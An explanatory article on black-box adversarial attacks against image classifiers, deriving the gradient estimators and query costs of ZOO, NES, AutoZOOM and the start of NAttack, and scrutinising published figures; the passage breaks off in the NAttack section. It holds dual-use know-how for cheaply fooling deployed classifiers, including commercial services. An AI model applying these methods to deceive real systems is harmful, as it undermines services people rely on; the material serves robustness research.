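# Black-box attacks with learned perturbation generators: AutoZOOM, NAttack, TREMBA and their query costs

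## Black-box attacks and why they need many queries

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In an image, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. For example, a classifier that labelled a photograph "bagel" with 97% confidence might label the altered version "grand piano", even though it still looks like a bagel to a person. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute such an alteration directly, because back-propagation, the procedure that trains a neural network, also gives the gradient of the network's output with respect to every pixel value. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, like any user of a commercial image-recognition service.

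Black-box attacks still work, but early ones needed hundreds of thousands of queries, sometimes millions, to alter a single photograph. Several later methods reduce that number by using machine learning on the attacker's side. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) searches over short lists of numbers, which an autoencoder expands into full images. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) learns a probability distribution whose samples are likely to fool the classifier. TREMBA trains a generator of alterations on a classifier that the attacker owns. The explanation for why these methods save queries comes from geometry in very many dimensions and needs only a little calculus.

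The target model is the classifier under attack. A query consists of sending it one image and receiving its answer. The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make per attacked image. The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds within that budget.

### Limits, goals and feedback

The original image x₀ is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, whose size must stay below a bound ε. The two most common measures of size are the L∞ and L2 norms. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, so ε = 0.05 lets every value move by up to 5% of its range. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) allows an L2 norm of √(0.001·d). For a colour image of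 299×299 pixels that is about 16.4, enough to move every value by 0.03, or to move only 268 of the 268,203 values from one extreme to the other.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict one wrong class chosen beforehand. Targeted attacks are much harder on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, because there are 1,000 classes.

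The difficulty of an attack also depends on what the target model returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker receives the class scores or probabilities. In a label-only attack, the attacker receives only the predicted class. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, with three levels of feedback and ε = 0.05 in the L∞ norm. With all the class probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images at a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6% at a median of 49,624. With only the predicted class, it succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, at a median of 2.7 million. Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries, but still more than score-based ones. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports thousands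 of queries for label-only attacks and dozens for the strongest score-based attacks.

Queries cost money and take time. Ilyas and colleagues looked at a commercial image filter that charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions, so an attack of a million queries cost about $2,400 for one image. Rate limits can slow an attack further.

### Surrogate models and transfer

A transfer attack needs no queries to compute its perturbation. The attacker uses white-box methods to compute it on a surrogate model, a classifier that the attacker owns and can differentiate, and then submits the perturbed input to the target model. The perturbation often works there too, which is called transfer, but targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on the commercial service Clarifai in which only 18% of the targeted examples transferred, although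 the attacker had computed them against an ensemble of surrogates.

In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) compared two transfer attacks with their own query-based attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 images. For the transfer attacks, they trained a surrogate with the same architecture as the target model on the target model's labels. The better transfer attack fooled the target model on 76.1% of images when any wrong class counted (untargeted), and on 11.5% when it had to produce a specific wrong class (targeted). The query-based attack reached 100% and about 97%, respectively. The surrogate's training started from only 150 images, which somewhat exaggerates the query-based attack's advantage, but the targeted gap is still very wide.

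Cheng and colleagues explain that a pure transfer attack fails when the surrogate's gradient points to a region that the target model still classifies correctly, because the attack has no way to correct the error. A toy experiment in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) shows this with a small neural network as the target and a linear classifier as the surrogate, both trained on the same data. Following the surrogate's gradient moved a sample across the surrogate's decision boundary but often not across the target's, and the attack fooled the target in only 29 of 100 cases. An attack can correct the error by querying the target, but this takes many queries.

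### The attack as a minimisation

A score-based attack needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to success. Let p_i(x) be the probability that the target model gives to class i for image x, and let y be the correct class. Chen and colleagues use the margin

f(x) = log p_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of log p_i(x)

for untargeted attacks. It compares the correct class with its strongest rival, and it turns negative at the moment the rival overtakes. For a targeted attack on class t the margin is the largest log p_i(x) among the other classes, minus log p_t(x), and again a negative value means success. The logarithm matters because a well-trained network usually puts nearly all its probability on one class, which leaves the raw probabilities of the others almost flat. (In practice attacks cut the margin off at zero or a little below, since going on pushing after success only adds distortion.)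 *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still states the attack in this form: minimise the margin, stop when it is negative, fail when the budget runs out. Each query thus doubles as a test for success.

If the attacker had the gradient ∇f, the rest would be routine. Projected gradient descent takes a small step downhill, pushes the result back inside the permitted ball around x₀, and repeats. For the L∞ bound the step uses only the signs of the gradient:

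x ← Π(x − η · sign(∇f(x)))

where η is the step size and Π is the push back into the ball. A black-box attacker can run the same loop with an estimate g in place of ∇f, and nearly the whole query bill comes from producing g.

### ZOO: one pixel value at a time

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimization, estimates the gradient in the most literal way. To find how f depends on the i-th pixel value, the attacker nudges that value up by a small h, then down by h, and compares:

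g_i = (f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)) / 2h

Here e_i is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues set h = 0.0001. The estimate is accurate but needs two queries per value. Inception-v3 takes images of 299×299×3 = 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and a hundred steps of descent would take more than 53 million.

Chen and colleagues therefore never compute a full gradient. Their attack repeatedly picks 128 values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries, and updates them together. It searches over a coarse noise image of 32×32×3 = 3,072 values, rather than all 268,203, and enlarges it to full size by interpolation. In this smaller space, with a limit of 1,500 iterations (384,000 queries), the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs. Its perturbations had about three times the L2 norm of those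 from a white-box attack.

The bagel photograph was one of the images for which the attack found no untargeted perturbation in the 3,072-value space, so Chen and colleagues used it as their hard case. They chose "grand piano" as the target class, to which the network gave a probability of 0.0006%. They enlarged the noise image to 64×64×3 after 2,000 iterations and to 128×128×3 after 10,000, and concentrated the later queries on regions where the noise had already changed most. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries at 256 per iteration. Without the staged enlargement, it had still not succeeded after 20,000 iterations.

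### Random directions and the NES gradient

Nudging one value at a time wastes queries, because a single pixel value hardly affects the answer. The alternative is to nudge all of them together. Draw a random direction u of length 1, move a small distance σ along it, and form

g = ((f(x + σu) − f(x)) / σ) · u

For small σ, the fraction is the slope of f along u, which equals u·∇f. The estimate is therefore the part of the gradient that lies along u. Averaging over q random directions recovers more of the gradient. AutoZOOM uses a rescaled version of this estimator.

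Ilyas and colleagues reached nearly the same formula by another route, natural evolution strategies (NES). NES replaces the question "how does f change at x?" with a question about averages. Put a Gaussian search distribution π(z|x) around the current image, with mean x and standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and consider the average loss of its samples:

J(x) = ∫ f(z) π(z|x) dz

The image x now enters only through π, a function the attacker knows completely. Differentiating under the integral, and using the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π, gives

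∇J(x) = ∫ f(z) ∇π(z|x) dz = E[ f(z) ∇log π(z|x) ]

No derivative of f appears on the right. For the Gaussian, log π(z|x) is −‖z − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/σ². Writing a sample as z = x + σδ, with δ standard Gaussian noise (not the perturbation here), turns this into δ/σ. Replacing the expectation by an average over n samples yields the NES estimate:

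∇J(x) ≈ (1/(nσ)) · Σ f(x + σδ_i) δ_i

The attacker queries the model with n noisy copies of the image and adds up the noise patterns, each weighted by the loss it produced.

The formula on its own is very noisy. Its largest term comes from f(x), which multiplies every δ_i but carries no information about direction, and dividing by σ = 0.001 scales it up a thousandfold. Ilyas and colleagues cancel this term by drawing the noise in opposite pairs, δ and −δ. Each pair then contributes (f(x + σδ) − f(x − σδ)) · δ, which is a finite difference along a random Gaussian direction.

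The word "natural" in NES is mostly left over from the canonical algorithm. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes that algorithm, which multiplies the search gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix so that the result does not depend on how the distribution is parameterised. For a Gaussian of fixed width, the matrix is the identity divided by σ², so the correction changes only the length of the step, which the sign in the L∞ update discards. A more serious issue is that NES estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss J rather than of f. The two gradients nearly agree where f is smooth and σ is small, but Li and colleagues suspect that they do not for some networks, which is part of the motivation for NATTACK.

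With 50 samples per estimate, the median of 11,550 queries reported above is enough for 231 steps. The whole targeted attack uses about 1/46 of the queries needed to estimate a single full gradient with ZOO's method.

Fifty samples are too few to determine 268,203 unknowns, so the gradient estimates must be poor. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) measured how poor an estimate can be and still fool a classifier. They set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest by coin toss, so about 60% were right overall, and then took one step along those signs with ε = 0.05. This fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

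*Prior Convictions* also proves that when the number of queries is far below d, the NES estimate is nearly the same as the least-squares estimate, which is optimal for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. A better way of averaging random directions will therefore not help much, and any large reduction in queries has to come from prior knowledge of where the gradient is likely to point. The paper uses the knowledge that gradients at successive steps are very similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.9) and that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Together, these reduce the mean number of queries for untargeted L∞ attacks on Inception-v3 from 1,735 to 1,117 and the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6%, with a limit of 10,000 queries.

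### When a smaller search space helps

Searching 3,072 numbers sounds easier than searching 268,203. Whether it is depends on how much of the gradient survives in the smaller space.

In the full input space, which has d dimensions, a random unit vector u captures a share (u·ḡ)² of the gradient's squared length, where ḡ is the gradient scaled to length 1. The squared components of u along any d perpendicular axes add up to 1, and each averages 1/d because u is equally likely to point in any direction. Since ḡ can be one of those axes, a random direction captures 1/d of the gradient's squared length on average, which is 1/268,203 for Inception-v3.

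Squared length is the right measure because the decrease in f that a step can guarantee is proportional to it. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, a downhill step of length |u·∇f|/L along u lowers f by at least (u·∇f)²/(2L), which is the captured squared length divided by 2L. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (2021) builds its convergence analysis on this kind of single-step decrease.

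Now restrict the search to a subspace of dimension d′, and let ρ be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies inside it. The same symmetry argument, applied within the subspace, shows that a random direction there captures 1/d′ of the part that lies inside, hence ρ/d′ of the whole. Compared with 1/d, the gain per query is

gain = (ρ/d′) / (1/d) = ρ·d/d′

ZOO's coarse noise image has d′ = 3,072 dimensions, so d/d′ is about 87. A subspace of this size that held the entire gradient would make each query 87 times as productive, and one that held a 10% share would make it about 8.7 times as productive. The break-even share is d′/d, or 1.15%, below which the attacker would do better to search the full space. A randomly chosen subspace holds exactly this share on average, since each of its 3,072 axes captures 1/d. A smaller search space therefore makes queries more productive only if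 it holds more of the gradient than a random subspace does on average.

Averaging over several directions reduces the subspace's advantage only slightly. A theorem of Cheng and colleagues on random-direction estimators implies that q directions, drawn uniformly within the subspace, capture a share of ρq/(q + d′ − 1). With q = 50 and ρ = 10%, this is 0.16%, against 0.019% in the full space, so the subspace is still better by a factor of 8.6. The subspace estimate can never capture more than ρ, so the full-space estimate is better when q is large enough. In this example that takes about 26,400 directions per estimate, far more than a query-efficient attack would use.

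Coarse grids do better than random subspaces because nearby pixels in an image tend to have similar gradients. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues averaged true gradients over square tiles and found that the results kept a fairly high cosine similarity with the originals, even for large tiles. This averaging projects the gradient onto the images that are constant within each tile, so ρ is the square of that cosine. Tiles of k×k pixels divide the dimension by k², so the grid reduces the number of queries when the cosine exceeds 1/k. For k = 6, the cosine only needs to exceed 0.17.

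The measured savings are well below the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues compared a plain random-direction attack with an otherwise identical one confined to a 50×50×3 grid. On three ImageNet classifiers, the mean number of queries fell from 1,309 to 910 (Inception-v3), from 749 to 372 (VGG-16) and from 673 to 429 (ResNet-50), and the success rate rose slightly each time. For Inception-v3, the grid cut the dimension 36-fold but the queries only 1.44-fold. Part of the gap comes from imperfect alignment between the grid and the gradient. Another part arises because these attacks take steps of fixed length, so progress grows with the cosine between estimate and gradient, which is the square root of the share of the gradient's squared length that the estimate captures. An 8.7-fold gain in that share therefore speeds progress only about 3-fold. Whether progress grows with the share or with its square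 root, the Inception-v3 result would fit a grid holding roughly 4 to 6% of the gradient's squared length, though this is a rough inference, not a measurement.

At the other extreme, the subspace can be a single line, such as the direction of a surrogate model's gradient. Then d′ = 1 and ρ = α², where α is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Even a cosine of 0.05 captures 0.25% of the squared length of the target's gradient, as much as 670 random directions. *Subspace Attack* (2019) uses surrogate gradients as search directions in this way. Cheng and colleagues instead bias random directions towards the surrogate's gradient, by an amount that depends on an estimate of α. Their attack needs 745 queries on Inception-v3 without a grid and 649 with one. They also found that the surrogate's gradient is most useful at the start and becomes less useful as the attack proceeds,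 so alignment depends on the point at which it is measured.

A grid may capture much of the gradient at x₀ and still contain no adversarial image within the permitted bound. This may have been the case for the bagel image. ZOO's search in the 3,072-value space failed on it, but a failed search doesn't prove that the space contained no such image.

### What changes with a nonlinear decoder

So far the small space has been flat, as it is for interpolation, meaning that every point in it is a weighted sum of fixed patterns. A learned decoder is usually a neural network D that maps a latent vector z, the short list of numbers the attack searches, to a full-size perturbation D(z). The earlier argument still applies to tiny changes in z. Changing z by a small w changes the perturbation by approximately Jw, where J is the matrix of derivatives of D at z. The reachable directions are therefore the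 span of J's columns, and ρ is the share of the gradient that lies in that span. But J changes with z, so the attack searches a different subspace after every step, and ρ measured at the start is a poor guide to its value fifty steps later.

The decoder also stretches some directions more than others, so uniform noise in z does not produce uniform noise in the image. The theorem of Cheng and colleagues covers uneven sampling at a single point. For one random unit direction, the captured share is the sum of λ_i (v_i·ḡ)², where the v_i are perpendicular directions in image space and the weights λ_i, which add up to 1, describe how strongly the sampling favours each. If the weights are equal across d′ directions, the sum is ρ/d′. With the same number of latent dimensions, the share exceeds ρ/d′ if the decoder puts its weight where the target's gradient tends to lie, but it can fall below break-even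 if the weight is elsewhere, even when ρ is fairly high. Training the decoder may therefore provide an advantage that a plain reduction in size does not.

Finite steps can also fail because a nonlinear decoder's output may not move in the direction its local derivatives predict. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* includes an extreme case in its toy experiment. The attack searches through a diffusion model, a network that produces a sample by many small denoising steps, and uses NES to estimate the target's gradient from 8 queries per step. It fooled the target in 10% of runs, compared with 29% for the transfer attack, which used no queries. Each denoising step pulled the sample back towards the original class and cancelled the progress made using the queries.

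## Searching through an autoencoder: AutoZOOM

AutoZOOM is a modified version of ZOO. It estimates gradients from random directions instead of one pixel value at a time, and it can search through a learned decoder instead of plain interpolation. Tu and colleagues tested each change with and without the other, and their results show that most of the reduction in queries comes from the random directions.

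### The objective

AutoZOOM sets no bound ε on the perturbation. It minimises the sum

f(x) = ‖x − x₀‖² + λ · Loss(x)

The first term, the distortion, is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. For a target class t, Loss(x) is the targeted margin described earlier, cut off at zero. The weight λ sets how much distortion the attack accepts in return for a better margin. While the target model predicts some other class, the loss pulls the image towards class t. Once the model predicts t, the loss is zero and the attack can lower f only by shrinking the perturbation, which it does until the prediction is about to flip back. The attack returns the least distorted successful image it finds.

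AutoZOOM sets no bound on the perturbation, so the first image that the model assigns to class t counts as a success, however distorted it is. This makes AutoZOOM's query counts hard to compare with those of attacks that must stay within ε.

The attack searches for a good latent vector z of d′ numbers instead of adjusting the image x directly. A decoder D maps z to a perturbation, giving x = x₀ + D(z). In the formulas below, d is the dimension of the space the attack searches, so d = d′ when it uses a decoder.

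### The gradient estimate and its scaling

At each step the attack draws a random unit vector u and forms

g = b · ((f(z + βu) − f(z)) / β) · u

where f(z) is short for f(x₀ + D(z)), β is a small step that Tu and colleagues set to 1/d, and b is a scaling factor. Apart from b, this is the random-direction estimate described earlier. It costs two queries. The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the estimates from q directions into ḡ, which costs q + 1 queries because they all share f(z).

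The scaling factor b is a compromise between an accurate mean and short individual estimates. A random direction captures 1/d of the gradient on average, so the mean of g over all directions is (b/d)·∇f. Setting b = d makes this mean equal to the gradient, but each estimate is then far too long, with an expected squared length of d·‖∇f‖². Setting b = 1 keeps each estimate short, but the mean is then d times shorter than the gradient.

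Tu and colleagues look for the best b with an error bound, their Theorem 1. Suppose that f is differentiable and that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

E‖ḡ − ∇f‖² ≤ 4·η(b)·‖∇f‖² + ((2q + 1)/q)·b²β²L²

where

η(b) = b²/d² + b²/(dq) + (b − d)²/d²

The function f need not be convex. The last term of the bound comes from the finite step β and goes to zero as β shrinks, so only η matters for the choice of b. The first two terms of η come from the squared length of the estimate and grow with b. The third comes from the shortened mean and is zero when b = d.

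The proof uses a smoothed version of f, its average over a small sphere around each point. The mean of g is exactly b/d times the smoothed function's gradient, which differs from ∇f by at most βdL/2. Averaging over q independent directions divides the variance by q, and the proof adds this variance to the squared error of the mean. The factor of 4 comes from using the inequality ‖a + c‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖c‖² twice, and this inequality is often far from tight.

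To find the best b, set the derivative of η to zero:

2b/d² + 2b/(dq) + 2(b − d)/d² = 0

Multiplying by d²q/2 gives bq + bd + (b − d)q = 0, hence

b* = dq / (2q + d)

If q is much smaller than d, b* is close to q. For one direction (q = 1) in a space of 3,072 values (d = 3,072), b* is 3,072/3,074, or about 0.9993. AutoZOOM therefore uses b = q.

### What the theorem proves

With b = q, the bound's coefficient becomes

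4·η(q) = 4·(1 − q/d + 2q²/d²)

which is close to 4 whenever q is much smaller than d. Tu and colleagues point out that it no longer depends on the dimension. This is true, but the bound is also too weak to show that the estimate is any good. An attacker who made no queries and always guessed that the gradient was zero would have an error of exactly ‖∇f‖², a quarter of what the theorem allows. The theorem even covers this case. With b = 0 the estimate is always zero, η(0) = 1, and the bound is again 4‖∇f‖². The bound is independent of dimension because b = q makes the estimate so short that its error can hardly exceed that of guessing zero.

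The bound stays loose even with many queries. At the best scaling, η(b*) = (q + d)/(2q + d), which falls towards 1/2 as q grows, so the bound never drops below 2‖∇f‖². But averaging over enough directions recovers the gradient as accurately as the attacker likes.

The exact error is easy to compute when β is very small. The squared length of ḡ consists of products of each estimate with itself and with the others, and adding them up gives

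E‖ḡ − ∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖² = 1 − 2b/d + b²/(qd) + (1 − 1/q)·b²/d²

For q = 1 and b = 1 this is 1 − 1/d. For d = 3,072, one direction therefore reduces the squared error by 0.03% compared with guessing a zero gradient. The theorem of Cheng and colleagues on random-direction estimates confirms that no other scaling does better with a single direction. With b = d, the error would be d − 1, or 3,071, times ‖∇f‖², so the choice of b matters greatly by this measure.

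For the attack it hardly matters at all. Cheng and colleagues object that the squared error depends on the length of the estimate, whereas attacks usually normalise the gradient and use only its direction. They therefore measure the error after giving each estimator its best possible scaling. AutoZOOM does not normalise the gradient explicitly, but it passes the estimate to an optimiser that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), and Adam has much the same effect. For every value it adjusts, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the value by s·m/√v, where s is the step size. Multiplying all gradients by a constant c multiplies m by c and √v by c, so the step stays the same. A constant b cancels too. (It changes only if q changes after the first success, and at that point AutoZOOM resets Adam anyway.)

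Adam also makes it less risky to use a single direction per step. With the default settings that Kingma and Ba recommend, the newest gradient has a weight of only 0.1 in m, Adam's running average of gradients, so each step draws on roughly the last ten directions.

### Before and after the first success

AutoZOOM uses one direction per step until the target model first predicts class t. After that it can use more directions, because a smaller perturbation requires finer adjustments. On ImageNet, Tu and colleagues found that using several directions at this stage lowered the final distortion, but the benefit levelled off at q = 4 directions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a single direction throughout gave distortions similar to ZOO's.

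The attack also adjusts the weight λ every 100 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and every 1,000 on ImageNet. It multiplies λ by ten if it has never succeeded and halves it otherwise. At the first success, it resets λ to its starting value.

This rule gives distortion almost no weight in the early search on ImageNet. With resizing as the decoder, attacks there take a mean of 14,229 queries to succeed, or about 7,100 iterations. Over that many iterations, the rule raises λ seven times, from 10 to 100 million.

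The starting value of λ also matters on the smaller images. On MNIST, starting at λ = 10 instead of 0.1 cuts the mean for AutoZOOM with resizing from 2,466 queries to 612. The documentation of the released code, *Autozoom Attack*, warns that a large constant makes the attack faster but increases the distortion.

### The two decoders

The simpler decoder is bilinear resizing, the same interpolation that ZOO uses. It needs no training.

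The other decoder is half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. Tu and colleagues train the autoencoder offline, without queries, to minimise the average L2 reconstruction error on natural images. The attack then discards the encoder and searches over the codes. Each code has 14×14 = 196 values for MNIST (25% of the image's values), 8×8×3 = 192 for CIFAR-10 (6.25%) and 32×32×3 = 3,072 for ImageNet (1.15%). Resizing starts from noise images of the same sizes.

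The first argument for the decoder is a known convergence rate. After T iterations, the error of gradient descent with estimated gradients shrinks like √(d/T), where d is the dimension of the search space, so reaching a given accuracy takes a number of iterations proportional to d. This rate alone would imply the full 87-fold saving on ImageNet, but it does not account for how much of the gradient the smaller space holds.

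The second argument is specific to autoencoders. Earlier researchers observed that successful adversarial noise often contains a faint "shadow", a pattern resembling the target class. Tu and colleagues reason that a decoder trained to reconstruct images should produce such shapes more easily.

The ImageNet decoder looks too simple to have learned what the target classes look like. According to the layers that Tu and colleagues list, it consists of three small convolutions (filters that combine neighbouring values) with enlargement steps in between, one of which is itself bilinear resizing. Those layers have only about 3,200 weights in total. Each output pixel depends on latent values from a small neighbourhood, so the decoder can shape local texture but has little room to store the appearance of a grand piano. It also receives no information about the target class, so any large-scale resemblance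 to that class has to come from the latent values, which the attack finds by querying.

The decoder's training goal also does not match its use, because it learns to produce photographs but the attack adds its output to a photograph as noise. A low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that the decoder can produce the changes the target model is sensitive to. Tu and colleagues do not measure how much of the target's gradient either decoder captures.

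### Targeted attacks on three datasets

Tu and colleagues selected 50 correctly classified images from each of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They attacked every image nine times, once for each wrong class. For ImageNet, they attacked Inception-v3 with 50 images and random target classes. They ran ZOO and AutoZOOM, each with both decoders. The table gives the mean number of queries to the first success when λ starts at 10.

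| Attack and decoder | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, resizing | 13,325 | 10,015 | 2,226,405 |
| ZOO, autoencoder | 12,102 | 4,893 | 1,588,920 |
| AutoZOOM, resizing | 612 | 624 | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM, autoencoder | 510 | 259 | 13,525 |

On ImageNet, AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50 images with either decoder and a limit of 200,000 queries. ZOO succeeded on only 76% of images with resizing and 92% with the autoencoder, although its limit of 20,000 iterations allowed 5.12 million queries. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, every attack succeeded at least 97% of the time.

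Two details of the small-image experiments do not fit their description. AutoZOOM's 99.89% success rate on MNIST is possible with 900 attacks but not with 450, so the experiments may have used 100 images instead of 50. A limit of 1,000 iterations at two queries each would also cap AutoZOOM at 2,000 queries, but it needed a mean of 2,466 on MNIST with λ starting at 0.1. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change which attack does best.

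IBM, where some of AutoZOOM's developers worked, reported in *Efficient adversarial robustness evaluation of AI models with limited access* (2019) that AutoZOOM reduces mean queries by at least 93%. This is true with the autoencoder, but with resizing the smallest reduction is 92%, on CIFAR-10. The percentages for MNIST and CIFAR-10 also depend on a slow baseline, because Tu and colleagues compare every attack with ZOO at a starting λ of 0.1. On MNIST, ZOO itself needs 63% fewer queries when λ starts at 10. When both attacks start there, AutoZOOM with the autoencoder needs 96.2% fewer queries than standard ZOO (a 26-fold reduction), instead of the reported 98.6%.

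Part of AutoZOOM's reduction in queries on ImageNet comes from allowing more distortion. Its first successful images had about three times the per-pixel distortion of ZOO's (0.000126 with resizing, against 0.0000425). Tu and colleagues also count the queries needed to get below a fixed distortion, but for targeted attacks on ImageNet they set this threshold at 0.0002, nearly five times ZOO's average distortion at first success.

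The untargeted experiments compare the two attacks with resizing only and use a stricter threshold of 0.00005. On ImageNet, AutoZOOM needed a mean of 1,695 queries for its first success, and ZOO needed 271,628, about 160 times as many. To get below the threshold, AutoZOOM needed 4,639 and ZOO needed 334,902, about 72 times as many. Requiring a small perturbation removes about half of AutoZOOM's advantage.

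### Why random directions save so much

With resizing still as the decoder, replacing ZOO's gradient estimate with AutoZOOM's divides the number of queries by 22 on MNIST, 16 on CIFAR-10 and 156 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the two attacks need similar numbers of iterations, about 8,700 for ZOO and 7,100 for AutoZOOM, but ZOO uses 256 queries per iteration and AutoZOOM uses 2.

This is surprising, because a random direction estimates the gradient no better per query than a batch of single values. In the 3,072-value space, ZOO's batch of 128 values takes 256 queries and captures on average 128/3,072 of the squared length of the gradient within that space. AutoZOOM's single direction takes 2 queries and captures on average 1/3,072. Both methods therefore average 1/6,144 per query.

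The advantage comes from taking steps more often. Adam's step size does not depend on how many queries went into the estimate, which favours an attack that takes many steps with few queries each. For a rough calculation, let r be the typical (root-mean-square) size of a partial derivative. ZOO moves 128 values by about s each, all in the right direction, and so lowers f by about 128·s·r, or s·r/2 per query.

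AutoZOOM moves all d′ values at once. For the i-th value, the estimates average (b/d′)·∂f/∂z_i, while their typical size is (b/d′)·‖∇f‖. The ratio m/√v therefore averages (∂f/∂z_i)/‖∇f‖. Multiplying each value's step by its derivative and adding up, f falls by

s · Σ (∂f/∂z_i)² / ‖∇f‖ = s·‖∇f‖ = s·r·√d′

or s·r·√d′/2 per query. AutoZOOM should thus need fewer queries by a factor of about √d′, which is 14 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 55 on ImageNet. The measured factors of 22, 16 and 156 are larger, especially on ImageNet. The calculation ignores curvature and the changes in λ, and the ImageNet figure for ZOO leaves out the attacks that failed. Still, it gives roughly the right size for the two small datasets and explains why the saving is much greater on ImageNet.

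### How much the smaller space saves

Both decoders shrink the search space, so comparing them does not show how much the shrinking itself helps. To measure that, Tu and colleagues ran AutoZOOM directly on the full-size perturbation. The autoencoder needed 35–40% fewer queries than this version on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the full-size search therefore took only about 1.6 times as many queries as a search in a space one-sixteenth the size.

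On ImageNet, the full-size attack did not succeed within 200,000 queries, and Tu and colleagues put the saving in queries at 95% or more. The NES attack also searches all 268,203 values, but its targeted attacks on Inception-v3 needed a median of 11,550 queries, fewer than AutoZOOM's mean with either decoder. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a median and the other a mean, and the NES attack worked under an L∞ bound. But they suggest that much of the 95% saving arises because AutoZOOM's own procedure, which uses a single direction per step, works poorly in a very large space.

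### What training the decoder adds

With random directions and λ starting at 10, the autoencoder needs 17% fewer queries than resizing on MNIST, 58% fewer on CIFAR-10 and 5% fewer on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, the difference is 704 queries on a mean of about 14,000, measured over 50 images. Tu and colleagues report no measure of spread. If the counts for individual images vary by about as much as their mean, each mean has a standard error of about 2,000 queries, so a gap of 704 could easily be chance. Adding the autoencoder to ZOO made a clearer difference on ImageNet, cutting queries by 29% and raising the success rate from 76% to 92%. But AutoZOOM with plain resizing needs less than a hundredth of the queries that ZOO needs with or without the autoencoder.

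The reduction in queries on CIFAR-10 is too large to dismiss in this way, but it depends on how much distortion the attacker will accept. The autoencoder's first successful images were about a quarter more distorted than those from resizing, and it needed more queries to get below a per-pixel distortion of 0.0015 (991 against 835). Tu and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder can refine some difficult images that resizing cannot, which would raise its average query count. When λ started at 1, however, the autoencoder reached the same threshold in 346 queries, against 1,006 for resizing. Learning the decoder seems to help on CIFAR-10, but how much depends heavily on λ.

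The 5% saving probably overstates the autoencoder's benefit, because the autoencoder was trained on the same classes that were used in the attacks. For ImageNet, Tu and colleagues chose ten classes at random, took all the attacked images from them and used the same ten as target classes. They then trained the autoencoder on about 9,000 other images from these classes. They call this data unlabelled, which is accurate for the training procedure, but someone has to know the classes to collect the images. An attacker who wanted to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need a much broader autoencoder, and how well that would work has not been tested.

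Tu and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder on data that closely matched the attacked images. They used 9,900 of the 10,000 test images for training and drew the attacked images from the other 100. For MNIST, they used 50,000 digits from MNIST8M, a much larger collection of the same kind of digits.

Tu and colleagues recommend resizing for testing a model's robustness in practice, because it is easy to set up and requires no training, and the autoencoder's gain over it is sometimes marginal. In the released code, resizing also lets the user choose any size for the small noise image, whereas each autoencoder fixes the size of its latent space. Tu and colleagues leave open whether a better autoencoder would have a larger advantage. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, attribute the weakness to the autoencoder's training,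 which teaches it only to reconstruct images and uses no information from a trained classifier. In their targeted tests on the ImageNet classifier VGG19, AutoZOOM succeeded on only 25.8% of images.

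## Learning a distribution of perturbations for each image: NAttack

For each image, NAttack learns a new probability distribution over perturbed versions, shifting the distribution until a sample from it is likely to fool the target model. AutoZOOM and the NES attack instead update a single image step by step to reduce a loss. Li and colleagues designed NAttack mainly to break defended classifiers, on which estimated gradients are often useless, and its advantage is clearest there.

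### From one image to a distribution

Let S be the set of permitted images, those within the bound ε of the original x₀, and let π(x′|θ) be a probability distribution over S with parameters θ. NAttack looks for the θ that minimises the average loss

J(θ) = ∫ f(x′) π(x′|θ) dx′

where f is the untargeted margin described earlier, cut off at zero. The NES attack uses almost the same integral, but only to estimate the gradient of f at the current image. For NAttack the average is the goal itself, so f does not need a useful gradient.

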